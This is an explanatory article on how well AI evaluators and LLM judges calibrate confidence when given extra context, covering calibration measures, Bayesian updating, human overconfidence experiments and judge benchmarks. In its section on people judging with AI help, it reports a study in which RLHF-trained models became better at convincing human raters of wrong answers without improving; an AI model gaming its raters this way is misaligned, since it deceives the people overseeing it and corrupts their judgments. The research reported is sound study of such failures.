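# Calibration of AI evaluators and graders when given additional context

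## What it means for an evaluator to be calibrated

In AI research, an evaluator is a person or program that judges the output or behaviour of an AI system. A teacher marking an essay that a chatbot wrote is an evaluator, and so is a program that picks the better of two replies. An evaluator that gives a mark or a verdict is also called a grader. When the evaluator is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that generates text for chatbots, researchers call it an LLM judge. Developers use LLM judges to rank models before release and to supply the reward signal in training, largely because human raters cannot keep up with the volume.

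An evaluator is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Context is whatever the evaluator sees beyond the item and the instruction to judge it, such as a source document, a reference answer, an explanation or another model's critique. Context can affect calibration because it can raise the evaluator's accuracy and confidence by different amounts.

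### Why an evaluator's confidence matters

An evaluator's confidence often determines how its verdict is used. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap judging service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, with no explanation. They accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the remaining items, 31% of 1,610 answer pairs, to GPT-6 Astra, a far more expensive OpenAI model. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. This approach works only if JEV is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. That was mostly true on public benchmarks, where JEV was right on 55% of the items with confidence below 0.6 and 98% of those with confidence of 1.

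Uncertain verdicts can also go to a person. For schoolwork, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut et al., 2026) proposes that software record the confident grades and a person review the others. In training, developers can give uncertain verdicts less weight. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) recommends this to keep noisy labels from corrupting the model that learns from them.

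Some procedures add context because the evaluator's confidence is low. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge searches the web and judges again. If it is still unsure, it withholds its verdict and flags the item for human review. If the retrieved text made the judge more confident without making it more accurate, the procedure would accept wrong verdicts instead of flagging them. To guard against this, it uses labelled examples to set a threshold that limits the error rate.

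People who build such systems can rarely look up how well calibrated a model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such results would be useful because *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence substantially overstated how often they were right.

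### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, the labels used to mark verdicts right or wrong. These labels can be wrong, and label errors make an evaluator look more overconfident than it is. When a member of Li's team rechecked disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark of supported and invented answers, GPT-6's errors fell from 32 to 4. Its verdicts stayed the same, but its accuracy on that sample rose from 87% to 98%.

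Confidence is the probability that an evaluator gives, or that researchers take it to give, to its own verdict being right. There are three common ways to get a number for it. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used all of them on seven open-weight models that graded chemistry and science answers against a rubric:

- Stated confidence is what the evaluator reports in words or numbers. The graders gave a score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
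- Sampling confidence is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. With five runs and a yes-or-no verdict, it can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.
- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the word it outputs as its verdict. The researchers added up the probabilities of the variants of "yes", or of "no", among the model's 20 likeliest next tokens.

These numbers can differ for the same verdict, and stated confidence can change with how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in their answers to factual and mathematical questions. They used three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and an offer to answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations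 between formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. These were small models answering questions, so the figures may not apply to a strong LLM judge, but they are still a good reason to keep the wording of the confidence question fixed when comparing an evaluator with and without context.

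### Three measures, and why calibration is only part of the story

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The researcher sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, acc_b their accuracy and conf_b their mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated evaluator scores 0. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins: one confidence signal in the Qwen2.5 experiments scored 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

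The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the confidence in verdict i and y_i is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and an evaluator gets its lowest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order matters, so any rescaling that preserves it leaves AUROC unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out.

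An evaluator can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers and get 70 verdicts right. Grader A reports 70% confidence every time. Grader B reports 95% on its correct verdicts and 85% on its wrong ones.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 92% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 |
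| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Grader A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the 30 errors. Grader B separates the errors from the rest perfectly, but only if the user knows to set the threshold at 90%. Someone who took B's numbers at face value and accepted everything above 80% would accept all 30 errors. The two graders have almost equal Brier scores because the score combines calibration with the ability to separate errors from the rest, and each grader does well on only one of these.

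Real systems show milder versions of the same split. On 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues could score with every method, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for sampling confidence. But stated confidence had a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147) and only half the resolution, the component of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much as Grader A's does.

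The methods ranked differently for the science graders. Averaged over the four larger models, stated confidence beat sampling confidence on both ECE and AUROC in all three datasets, likely because all five runs agreed 89.5% of the time, which gave most grades the same sampling confidence. Token probability was worse calibrated than stated confidence but slightly better at discrimination on two of the datasets. No method was strong, even for the larger models. When errors among automatically accepted grades were limited to 10%, their best average result on any dataset was 31% of grades accepted, and their best on a set of long chemistry answers was under 4%.

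Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ordering matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence is so often on the wrong scale that only its ordering is informative. The answer depends largely on how the user sets the threshold for accepting verdicts. A threshold fitted to labelled examples mainly needs good ordering. A user who tolerates 10% errors and therefore accepts every verdict above 90% confidence is relying on calibration. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tried that rule with GPT-4 as the judge, and its results show the rule's limits. Calibration also matters for a fitted threshold when context is added. If the context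 raises all the confidence scores, a threshold fitted without it lets more errors through, even though AUROC may not change.

### The confidence-accuracy gap and the effect of context on it

The confidence-accuracy gap is the simplest summary of overconfidence:

gap = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one is underconfidence. Grader B's gap is 92 − 70 = 22 points. Li and colleagues had JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 check 200 general responses for invented content without a reference. The judges matched the human labels 54% to 56% of the time, but their mean confidence was between 91% and 96%, so their gaps were about 38 to 40 points.

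Unlike ECE, the gap has a sign, which makes it the more natural measure of whether context makes an evaluator overconfident. However, opposite errors cancel in the gap. Grader B is 5 points underconfident on its right verdicts and 85 points overconfident on its wrong ones. These errors partly cancel in the gap, which is 22 points, but add up in the ECE, which is 0.29.

The context effect on the gap is the change that context brings:

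context effect = (change in mean confidence) − (change in accuracy)

If a reference answer raises an evaluator's mean confidence from 70% to 85% and its accuracy from 65% to 75%, the effect is 15 − 10 = 5 points. The evaluator became more accurate but also more overconfident. For an overconfident evaluator, a negative effect means that context narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. The effect measures only the change in this gap, so an evaluator that was already badly overconfident can show an effect of zero.

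### What correct updating looks like

Rising confidence is no fault in itself. An evaluator that learns something useful ought to become surer, and the question is how much surer.

Suppose an evaluator must say whether each answer in a set is correct, and knows only that 60% of them are. Its best policy is to call every answer correct with 60% confidence, and it will be right 60% of the time. Suppose it then receives the result of a check that is right 80% of the time, for correct and incorrect answers alike. Out of 100 answers, the check passes 48 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 incorrect ones. That makes 56 passes, of which 48 (86%) are correct, and 44 failures, of which 32 (73%) are incorrect. An evaluator that updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, calls the 56 passes correct with 86% confidence and the 44 failures incorrect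 with 73% confidence. Its mean confidence is then 80%, and so is its accuracy, (48 + 32) / 100. Both have risen by 20 points, so the context effect is zero.

This is consistent with a basic theorem about learning, stated in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), that the expected belief after new evidence equals the belief before it. The theorem concerns belief in a fixed claim, here "this answer is correct", and that belief still averages 60% after the check: 86% on 56 answers and 27% on the other 44. Confidence in the verdict rises because the evaluator switches its verdict on those 44. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove more generally that someone who updates correctly and changes their beliefs must on average become more certain. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the belief, and in the example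 it falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.16.

Now suppose the evaluator believes that the check is right 95% of the time. It still follows the check, so its verdicts and its 80% accuracy don't change. But because it applies Bayes' rule with the wrong reliability, it is 97% confident where the check passes an answer and 93% confident where the check fails one. Its mean confidence is now about 95%, which is 15 points above its accuracy, where before there was no gap. Augenblick and Rabin find the same result for overweighted signals in general, with beliefs that move too far and end up too certain.

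The harm from overconfidence depends on how the verdicts are used. If verdicts below 90% confidence go to a person, the evaluator that updates correctly sends all 100, while the one that trusts the check too much sends none and lets 20 errors through. AUROC is 0.6 for both evaluators, so it would not reveal this difference. The check still improves the over-trusting evaluator's Brier score from 0.24 to 0.18, though correct updating would bring it to 0.16. A widening calibration gap is therefore not, on its own, a good reason to remove the context.

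Irrelevant text should not change an evaluator's confidence or accuracy. *Bayesian Learning* (Baley and Veldkamp, 2022) describes a signal with no information as having zero precision, so it leaves beliefs unchanged. Researchers can test for this with placebo context, which looks like real context but carries no information about the right verdict. An evaluator that starts with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy would stay there if it updated correctly. If it mistook a coin flip for a check that is right 80% of the time, its average confidence would rise to about 79% while its accuracy fell to 50%.

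In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. Whether LLM judges do the same is a separate empirical question. If they do, a vague explanation would widen the gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy, and a decisive reference answer might leave the judge underconfident.

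### Three ways the gap can widen

Confidence can rise while accuracy stays flat. The classic human example is Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment, in which psychologists read more and more of a case history. Language models show signs of something similar. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that average confidence rose when they placed irrelevant passages beside one that supported the right answer.

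Confidence can also hold steady while accuracy falls, and a researcher who watches only for rising confidence will miss this. Misleading context is the obvious cause. The models that Liu and colleagues tested kept roughly the same confidence, with worse calibration, when some of the passages supported a wrong answer. Harder material can also lower accuracy without lowering confidence, even when no context is added. Radharapu and colleagues found that a judge built on Llama 8B had an ECE of 0.04 for its stated confidence on RewardBench, a fairly easy benchmark, and 0.19 on the harder JudgeBench. They attribute the lower ECE to high accuracy on the easy items, which makes habitual overconfidence look like calibration. Researchers who add context to easy items could mistake overconfidence for calibration in the same way.

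Confidence and accuracy can also rise at different rates, as with the over-trusted check, where confidence gained 35 points and accuracy 20. This pattern is probably the easiest to overlook, because anyone reporting accuracy alone would record a success. It may also be the easiest to tolerate, because the context improves accuracy. The natural fix is to keep the context and scale the confidence down, but that requires local data and doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues fitted a correction to JEV's probabilities on a small sample of each benchmark, it improved them on new HaluEval items but made them worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

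## People given more information

Psychologists studied how extra information affects confidence long before anyone used language models as judges. In the usual design, a person makes a judgment, gives the probability that it is right, then receives more information and does both again. The researchers know the right answers, so they can track accuracy and confidence separately as information is added.

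### Oskamp's case file

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) is one of the earliest and best known of these experiments, according to Plous in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Oskamp asked 32 people (eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates) to read the file of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man with a history of "adolescent maladjustment". The first of the file's four parts introduced Kidd as a war veteran working for a floral decorating studio. The other three covered, in order, his childhood, his school and college years, and his army service and later life.

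After each part, the judges answered the same 25 questions about Kidd. Oskamp based the questions on facts about the case, but answering them required clinical judgment based on a general impression of him. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right, and the confidence scale ran from 20% to 100%.

| | Part 1 | Parts 1–2 | Parts 1–3 | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.0% | 23.0% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
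| Mean confidence | 33.2% | 39.2% | 46.0% | 52.8% |
| Gap (points) | 7.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 25.0 |

Between the first part and the last, mean confidence rose by 19.6 points and accuracy by 1.8, so the context effect on the gap between them was 17.8 points. By the end, the judges expected to have about 13 of the 25 questions right but had 7. Plous reports that more than 90% of the judges were overconfident after the fourth part, so a few extreme people did not produce this average. Training made no visible difference among psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates, but with eight people in one group and six in another, only a large difference would have shown up.

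The judges also changed fewer answers each time they went through the questions. People who formed a view of Kidd early and read the rest of the file as support for it would do this. Good reasoners would too, since each new part of a file should usually matter less when more has come before. But nearly three quarters of the answers the judges were settling on were wrong.

These numbers may not apply to grading, because accuracy was so close to chance. The file evidently held little that helped the judges answer these questions, so the experiment can't show what helpful information does. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions however much they know. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), which Plous describes, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, with a mean confidence of 68%. When they predicted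 whether stocks would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time, with a confidence of 65%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as accuracy rose towards 80%, and above that people often became underconfident. Difficulty may therefore explain some of the gap that Oskamp's judges showed at every stage, but it doesn't explain why the gap more than tripled, because the questions stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed.

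Another problem is that all 25 questions were about one man, Kidd. If he was unusual, a single misleading impression could have led all 32 judges to the same wrong answers, and a different case might have produced a different curve. Each judge also answered the same questions four times, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from repetition rather than from reading more about him.

### Racehorses, football and basketball

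*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) described an experiment with eight experienced handicappers, people who predict horse races from the horses' past records. The fullest account of its design is in *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter that the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published for intelligence analysts and their managers. Slovic showed each handicapper a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the last race. Each handicapper picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most want to have. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, with all identifying details removed, once at each level of information, and gave his confidence each time on a scale from 0 to 100%.

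*Additional information*, an online chapter on decision-making, describes eight handicappers who predicted the winners of 10-horse races. With five variables, they picked the winner 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and were 19% confident. Their confidence rose to 24% with 10 variables and to over 30% with 40, but their average accuracy stayed at 17%, so the gap grew from 2 points to more than 13. All eight became more confident, although three became less accurate, three stayed about the same and two improved.

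The handicappers had chosen the variables themselves, and each saw the ones he considered most useful first, so it's not very surprising that the later variables added little accuracy. Yet the handicappers' confidence rose by more than 11 points as they received the later variables, which is surprising because they had ranked this material as less important.

Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time to see whether they would rank the horses the same way. According to the passage of his talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), their rankings were inconsistent, and became more so as they received more variables. This held whether Slovic measured changes in the predicted winner, changes in any of the five ranks, or the total distance horses moved in the rankings. In the terms used for language models, stated confidence rose while sampling confidence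 fell. The inconsistency may also help explain why accuracy stayed flat. The extra variables could have added some useful information that the handicappers lost by combining it differently each time.

Eight people is a small sample, and Slovic was describing research still in progress. But *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) later reported the same pattern in three studies. In one of them, as the psychologist Art Markman describes it on The Health Care Blog, college football experts predicted the winners and point spreads of games between unnamed teams. They began with six statistics about each team, such as average yards gained per game, and received six more at a time until they had 30. With six statistics, they picked the winner 63% of the time and were 68% confident. With all 30, they were right 67% of the time and 79%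 confident.

Accuracy rose by 4 points and confidence by 11, so the gap between them grew from 5 points to 12. Markman treats the change in accuracy as negligible. If that change is real, the context effect is 7 points, much smaller than Oskamp's 17.8. From the first judgment to the last, the football experts did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the widening gap is not confined to tasks in which people are almost guessing.

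Extra information can also make people less accurate. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score. Half also saw the teams' names. Knowing the names reduced participants' accuracy because they relied less on the statistics. One cause was a tendency to bet on familiar teams against the odds. The names nevertheless made basketball fans more confident, and the fans believed the names improved their predictions. In a further experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

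This experiment compared people who saw the team names with people who did not, so repeated judgments of the same game can't explain its result. The names also differed from Oskamp's case file, which seems to have been merely unhelpful. Fans probably do know relevant things about the teams, but that knowledge distracted them from better evidence that everyone already had. A teacher who learns which student wrote an essay may be in a similar position.

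### Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their own limited ability to use additional information. Suppose a statistical model could correctly predict 79% of football games from 30 statistics, while a person with the same statistics could predict only 67%. A confidence of 79% would be right for the model but 12 points too high for the person, who would be right that the statistics are informative but would overestimate how well they had used them.

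Research on how experts weigh evidence supports this idea. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which stock market analysts predicted the price growth of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield and earnings growth, then reported how much weight they had given each figure. Weights estimated by regression from their actual predictions described their judgments better than the weights they reported. At least eight studies in different fields followed this approach. Experts typically overestimated the importance of minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. Someone who believes a prediction takes 30 statistics into account, when it really depends on four or five, will see going from six statistics to 30 as a good reason for more confidence.

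Markman suggests instead that because evidence is often ambiguous, a large amount of it gives people more freedom to pick out the parts that fit what they already believe. The Center for the Study of Intelligence similarly says that intelligence analysts often form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit. This would explain why Oskamp's judges changed fewer and fewer answers.

If people become overconfident because their capacity is limited, their confidence should rise too much whenever they get more new evidence than they can use, even if all of it is clear and points the same way. If they become overconfident because they read selectively, the rise should be greatest when the evidence is mixed, because uniform evidence leaves nothing to select. A researcher could test this by varying the amount and the consistency of the evidence separately. However, the Center for the Study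 of Intelligence notes that contradictory information sometimes lowers an analyst's confidence.

The effect of more information also depends on its kind. According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence, more detail about factors an analyst has already considered does little to improve accuracy, and neither does information about factors that have no real influence on the judgment. Most of the information analysts receive falls into these two groups, and it makes them more confident because their conclusion seems to rest on so much data. Analysts become more accurate when they get a more accurate value for a factor that matters, or better understand how the factors fit together. If this is right, a long background document could make a grader of AI answers more confident but no more accurate, while one correct figure that settles the question could raise accuracy more than confidence,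 the reverse of what Oskamp found.

### An experiment in which information reduced overconfidence

In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) found that people became less overconfident as they received more information. Their participants predicted quantities instead of choosing among answers. Some gave a single best estimate. Others gave a low value and a high value, which they thought the true quantity had a 5% and a 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. For a well-calibrated person, the true quantity should lie between the two values 90% of the time.

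The intervals were too narrow, as they usually are in such experiments. Plous describes a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) that covered nearly 15,000 judgments in which people gave intervals meant to contain the truth 98% of the time, but which contained it 68% of the time. Peterson and Pitz found that this kind of overconfidence declined when people had more information, because their predictions became more accurate and their intervals became wider.

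The improvement in accuracy is consistent with the other experiments, because these participants could evidently use the information they received, while Oskamp's judges and Slovic's handicappers on average could not. If accuracy rises enough, the gap between confidence and accuracy can shrink even when confidence also rises.

The wider intervals are harder to explain, because someone who updates correctly should usually become more certain with more evidence. Peterson and Pitz report that people with less information gave more extreme estimates and were more certain about them. A likely explanation is that a few cues suggested a simple story, and further cues showed how many outcomes were possible. The added information would then have corrected an error that people made when they knew little, whereas evidence normally helps by ruling possibilities out.

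How researchers ask about confidence may matter as much as the information they provide. Oskamp, Slovic and Tsai's team asked people how likely a chosen answer was to be right. People answering that question may think about how well they can support the answer, and more material gives them more support. When asked for a range instead, they may think about how far the truth could be from their best guess, and more material can suggest more ways to be wrong. After reading the same page, one person could plausibly become more confident on the first question and less certain on the second. This remains a conjecture, because no experiment described here put both questions to the same people about the same items. Ghosh and colleagues found a parallel in language models, where three ways of asking for confidence gave results that hardly agreed.

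Most graders of AI output are closer to Oskamp's judges, because they pick a verdict, such as "correct" or "answer A is better", and say how sure they are. A grader who gives a mark out of 100 could instead give a range of marks, and the 1986 result suggests extra information might then have a different effect.

### A statistical aid and feedback on past judgments

Context can also be someone else's verdict. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) let people choose whether to see a statistical equation's prediction before making their own. Participants played a new lawyer predicting whether prospective jurors thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their own lives. The "jurors" were real respondents to a national survey. Participants saw each one's age, party affiliation, alcohol use, attendance at religious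 services and opinion of premarital sex, then gave a prediction and a confidence between 50% and 100%.

The equation used the same five facts. The researchers told participants that it had been right on 77% of the cases used to build it. It was right on 74% of the new cases in the experiment. Participants could click a button to see its prediction and the probability it gave that prediction.

In the first experiment, with 114 students, those without the equation were right about 61% of the time and those with it 65%. Mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore slightly smaller with the equation, about 12 points instead of 14, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The equation also improved discrimination, which is how well students' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

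This result is better than those of Oskamp and Slovic, but the equation could have helped much more. Anyone who always copied it would have been right 74% of the time. Participants looked at it in only 30% to 43% of cases, depending on the group, and sometimes overruled it. Afterwards, Sieck and Arkes asked them how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received no feedback during the experiment guessed 61%, but the true figure was about 24%.

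Overconfidence may thus lead people to ignore useful context as well as trust useless context too much. Sieck and Arkes wanted to know whether telling people how well they were doing would reduce their overconfidence and lead them to use the equation more. This seemed promising because, as Plous notes, weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers regularly find out whether they were right, and they show little or no overconfidence.

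People who were told the right answer after each of 120 practice cases were just as overconfident on the next 60 cases as people who had received no feedback. In the second experiment, with 148 paid participants, Sieck and Arkes showed some people a graph of their mean confidence beside their accuracy and asked them whether they were overconfident. This had no significant effect either. Asking people to reflect several times on how they did when they disagreed with the equation made them consult it more often. Their Brier score and discrimination improved, but they remained as overconfident as before.

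The third experiment made the feedback harder to ignore. After seeing the graph, participants had to enter from memory their average confidence, their accuracy, and the direction and size of the adjustment they should make to their confidence. They could not continue until every entry was correct. On the later cases, overconfidence was 6 points with the feedback and 10 points without it. Confidence was 74% either way, so the difference came from accuracy, which was 68% with the feedback and 64% without it. Accuracy was higher because participants who received the feedback looked at the equation in 68% of cases instead of 48% and agreed with it more often.

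In a separate test without the equation, feedback alone lowered mean confidence from 74.6% to 71.1%, while accuracy was 56% to 58%. Participants were still more than 13 points overconfident, even though they had just worked out how much to lower their confidence and typed in the number. Sieck and Arkes suggest that confidence didn't fall in the main experiment because participants saw the equation's probabilities, which averaged about 75%, and adjusted their confidence towards them.

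When an evaluator sees another system's verdict with a confidence attached, that number can directly change the evaluator's own confidence, whether or not it improves accuracy. In this experiment the effect was fairly harmless because the equation was well calibrated. It gave probabilities of about 75% and was right 74% of the time. An equally accurate aid that gave probabilities of 95% could have made participants much more overconfident.

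### People judging with help from AI

Language models usually explain their answers, and an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

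This resembles Oskamp's result, except that the additional text came from the same source as the answer. A longer explanation from a model is not independent evidence, because a model that has given a wrong answer can usually write a long defence of it. Steyvers and colleagues partly remedied the problem by rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence. People's estimates then became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Sieck and Arkes's participants likewise seem to have picked up the equation's probabilities, so in both studies what people learned about the aid's uncertainty affected their own confidence.

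Source passages are an alternative to explanations that lets people check an answer for themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether factual claims were true. Some read explanations by ChatGPT and others read passages retrieved by a search system. People who read explanations were faster than those who read passages and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people both was no better than giving them the passages alone. Average accuracy doesn't show that explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. Whether a model's explanations are worth showing therefore depends largely on its error rate.

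Training can make the problem worse. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that human raters approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. The study compared two versions of a model, not judging with and without context, so it doesn't measure how context affects the gap. It does show that persuasive material can become less useful to an evaluator while looking better.

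Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices who could use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were better calibrated than novices who could use only the internet. Both groups were substantially overconfident. The participants answered questions instead of grading someone else's answers, but those with the models had to decide how far to believe them. At any stated confidence above 40%, the group with the models had higher average scores. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with the models scored about 45% on average and those without about 35%.

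A gap of 55 points at full confidence is still very large, and the calibration curves alone can't show which group was more overconfident on average. A curve shows how accurate people are at each level of confidence, but not how often they use each level. Suppose the group without the models was usually 40% confident and the group with them was usually 100% confident. The second group could then have the better curve but the larger average gap, because it more often used the end of the scale where overconfidence is worst. Measuring the effect of context on the average gap would require each group's mean confidence and mean accuracy on the same questions.

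The control group could search the internet, so the result compares one source of help with another. That may be the more useful comparison in practice, since few people check AI output without a search engine. The result suggests that a strong model can improve people's accuracy enough to make their confidence better founded, even though they believe too much of what they read. Earlier work with equations and case files gave little reason to expect this, because either people did not use those aids or the aids contained little they could use.

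## LLM judges alone and LLM judges shown competing answers or critiques

Oskamp's judges were only slightly overconfident at first. Many LLM judges are far more overconfident before they receive any context, so added context can either narrow or widen the gap between their confidence and accuracy.

### Overconfidence before any context is added

Tian and colleagues asked 14 judges to pick the better answer in each of the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The researchers recorded each judge's stated confidence, its sampling confidence over ten runs and, for eight of the models, the token probability of its verdict. The accuracy figures below come from the runs with stated confidence.

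| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, sampling | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 27% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

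A judge's mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its ECE, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on mean confidence. The limit is close to the actual mean for a judge that is overconfident at nearly every confidence level. It is 89% for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, although Qwen3-235B was right far more often. These judges seem to have been about equally confident regardless of their accuracy, so the differences in their calibration came mostly from differences in accuracy.

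Repeating the question didn't reliably improve calibration. Sampling confidence had a higher ECE than stated confidence for nine of the 14 judges. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE nearly doubled, probably because it gave the same verdict in almost every run. DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated with sampling, and taking the majority verdict of ten runs also raised its accuracy from 77% to 85%.

The largest of these numbers should be read with some caution, because six judges were right less than half the time on a choice between two answers, where guessing would get 50%. Tian and colleagues don't explain this. The wrong answers may have been unusually attractive, or the researchers may have counted replies without a usable verdict as errors, in which case the ECE partly measures failures to follow the format.

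The prompt may also affect calibration. It asked for the verdict first, then the confidence, then the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had to give its verdict and confidence before writing any analysis. The three judges with the lowest ECE for stated confidence are all reasoning models. In their JudgeBench experiment, Radharapu and colleagues had every judge reason and describe its uncertainty before the verdict. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.15 for its stated confidence, compared with 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B in the other study. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a baseline applies only to a particular judge and prompt, so an experiment on context has to measure its own.

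All 14 judges date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models are not necessarily better calibrated, since GPT-5.4 had a gap of about 40 points in the JEV tests.

### What the TH-Score adds

ECE averages over all verdicts, including those in the middle of the scale that a user would send to a person anyway. Tian and colleagues therefore propose the TH-Score, which covers only verdicts near the ends of the confidence scale:

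TH-Score = (e^(a − 0.5) − 1) × c

Here c is the percentage of verdicts with confidence within a margin ε (usually 10 points) of 0 or 100%, and a is the accuracy of those verdicts. A judge scores 0 if it is right half the time in these bands, and below 0 if it is right less often.

GPT-4.1 placed 133 of its 350 verdicts (38%) in the bands and got 111 of them right (83%). The formula gives (e^0.33 − 1) × 38, or about 15.1. The published score is 7.55, half of that, and the other published scores are also about half what the formula gives. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of judges, but it matters when comparing new results with the published ones.

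The TH-Score's two components are more useful than the score itself. A user who accepted only GPT-4.1's most confident verdicts would have had 83% accuracy instead of 63%, even though its ECE of 0.26 suggests that its confidence is of little use. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same TH-Score, 7.01, with 59% of its verdicts in the bands and 71% of those correct. It would therefore give the user many more automatic verdicts than GPT-4.1, but with a much higher error rate. Which is preferable depends on how serious an error is.

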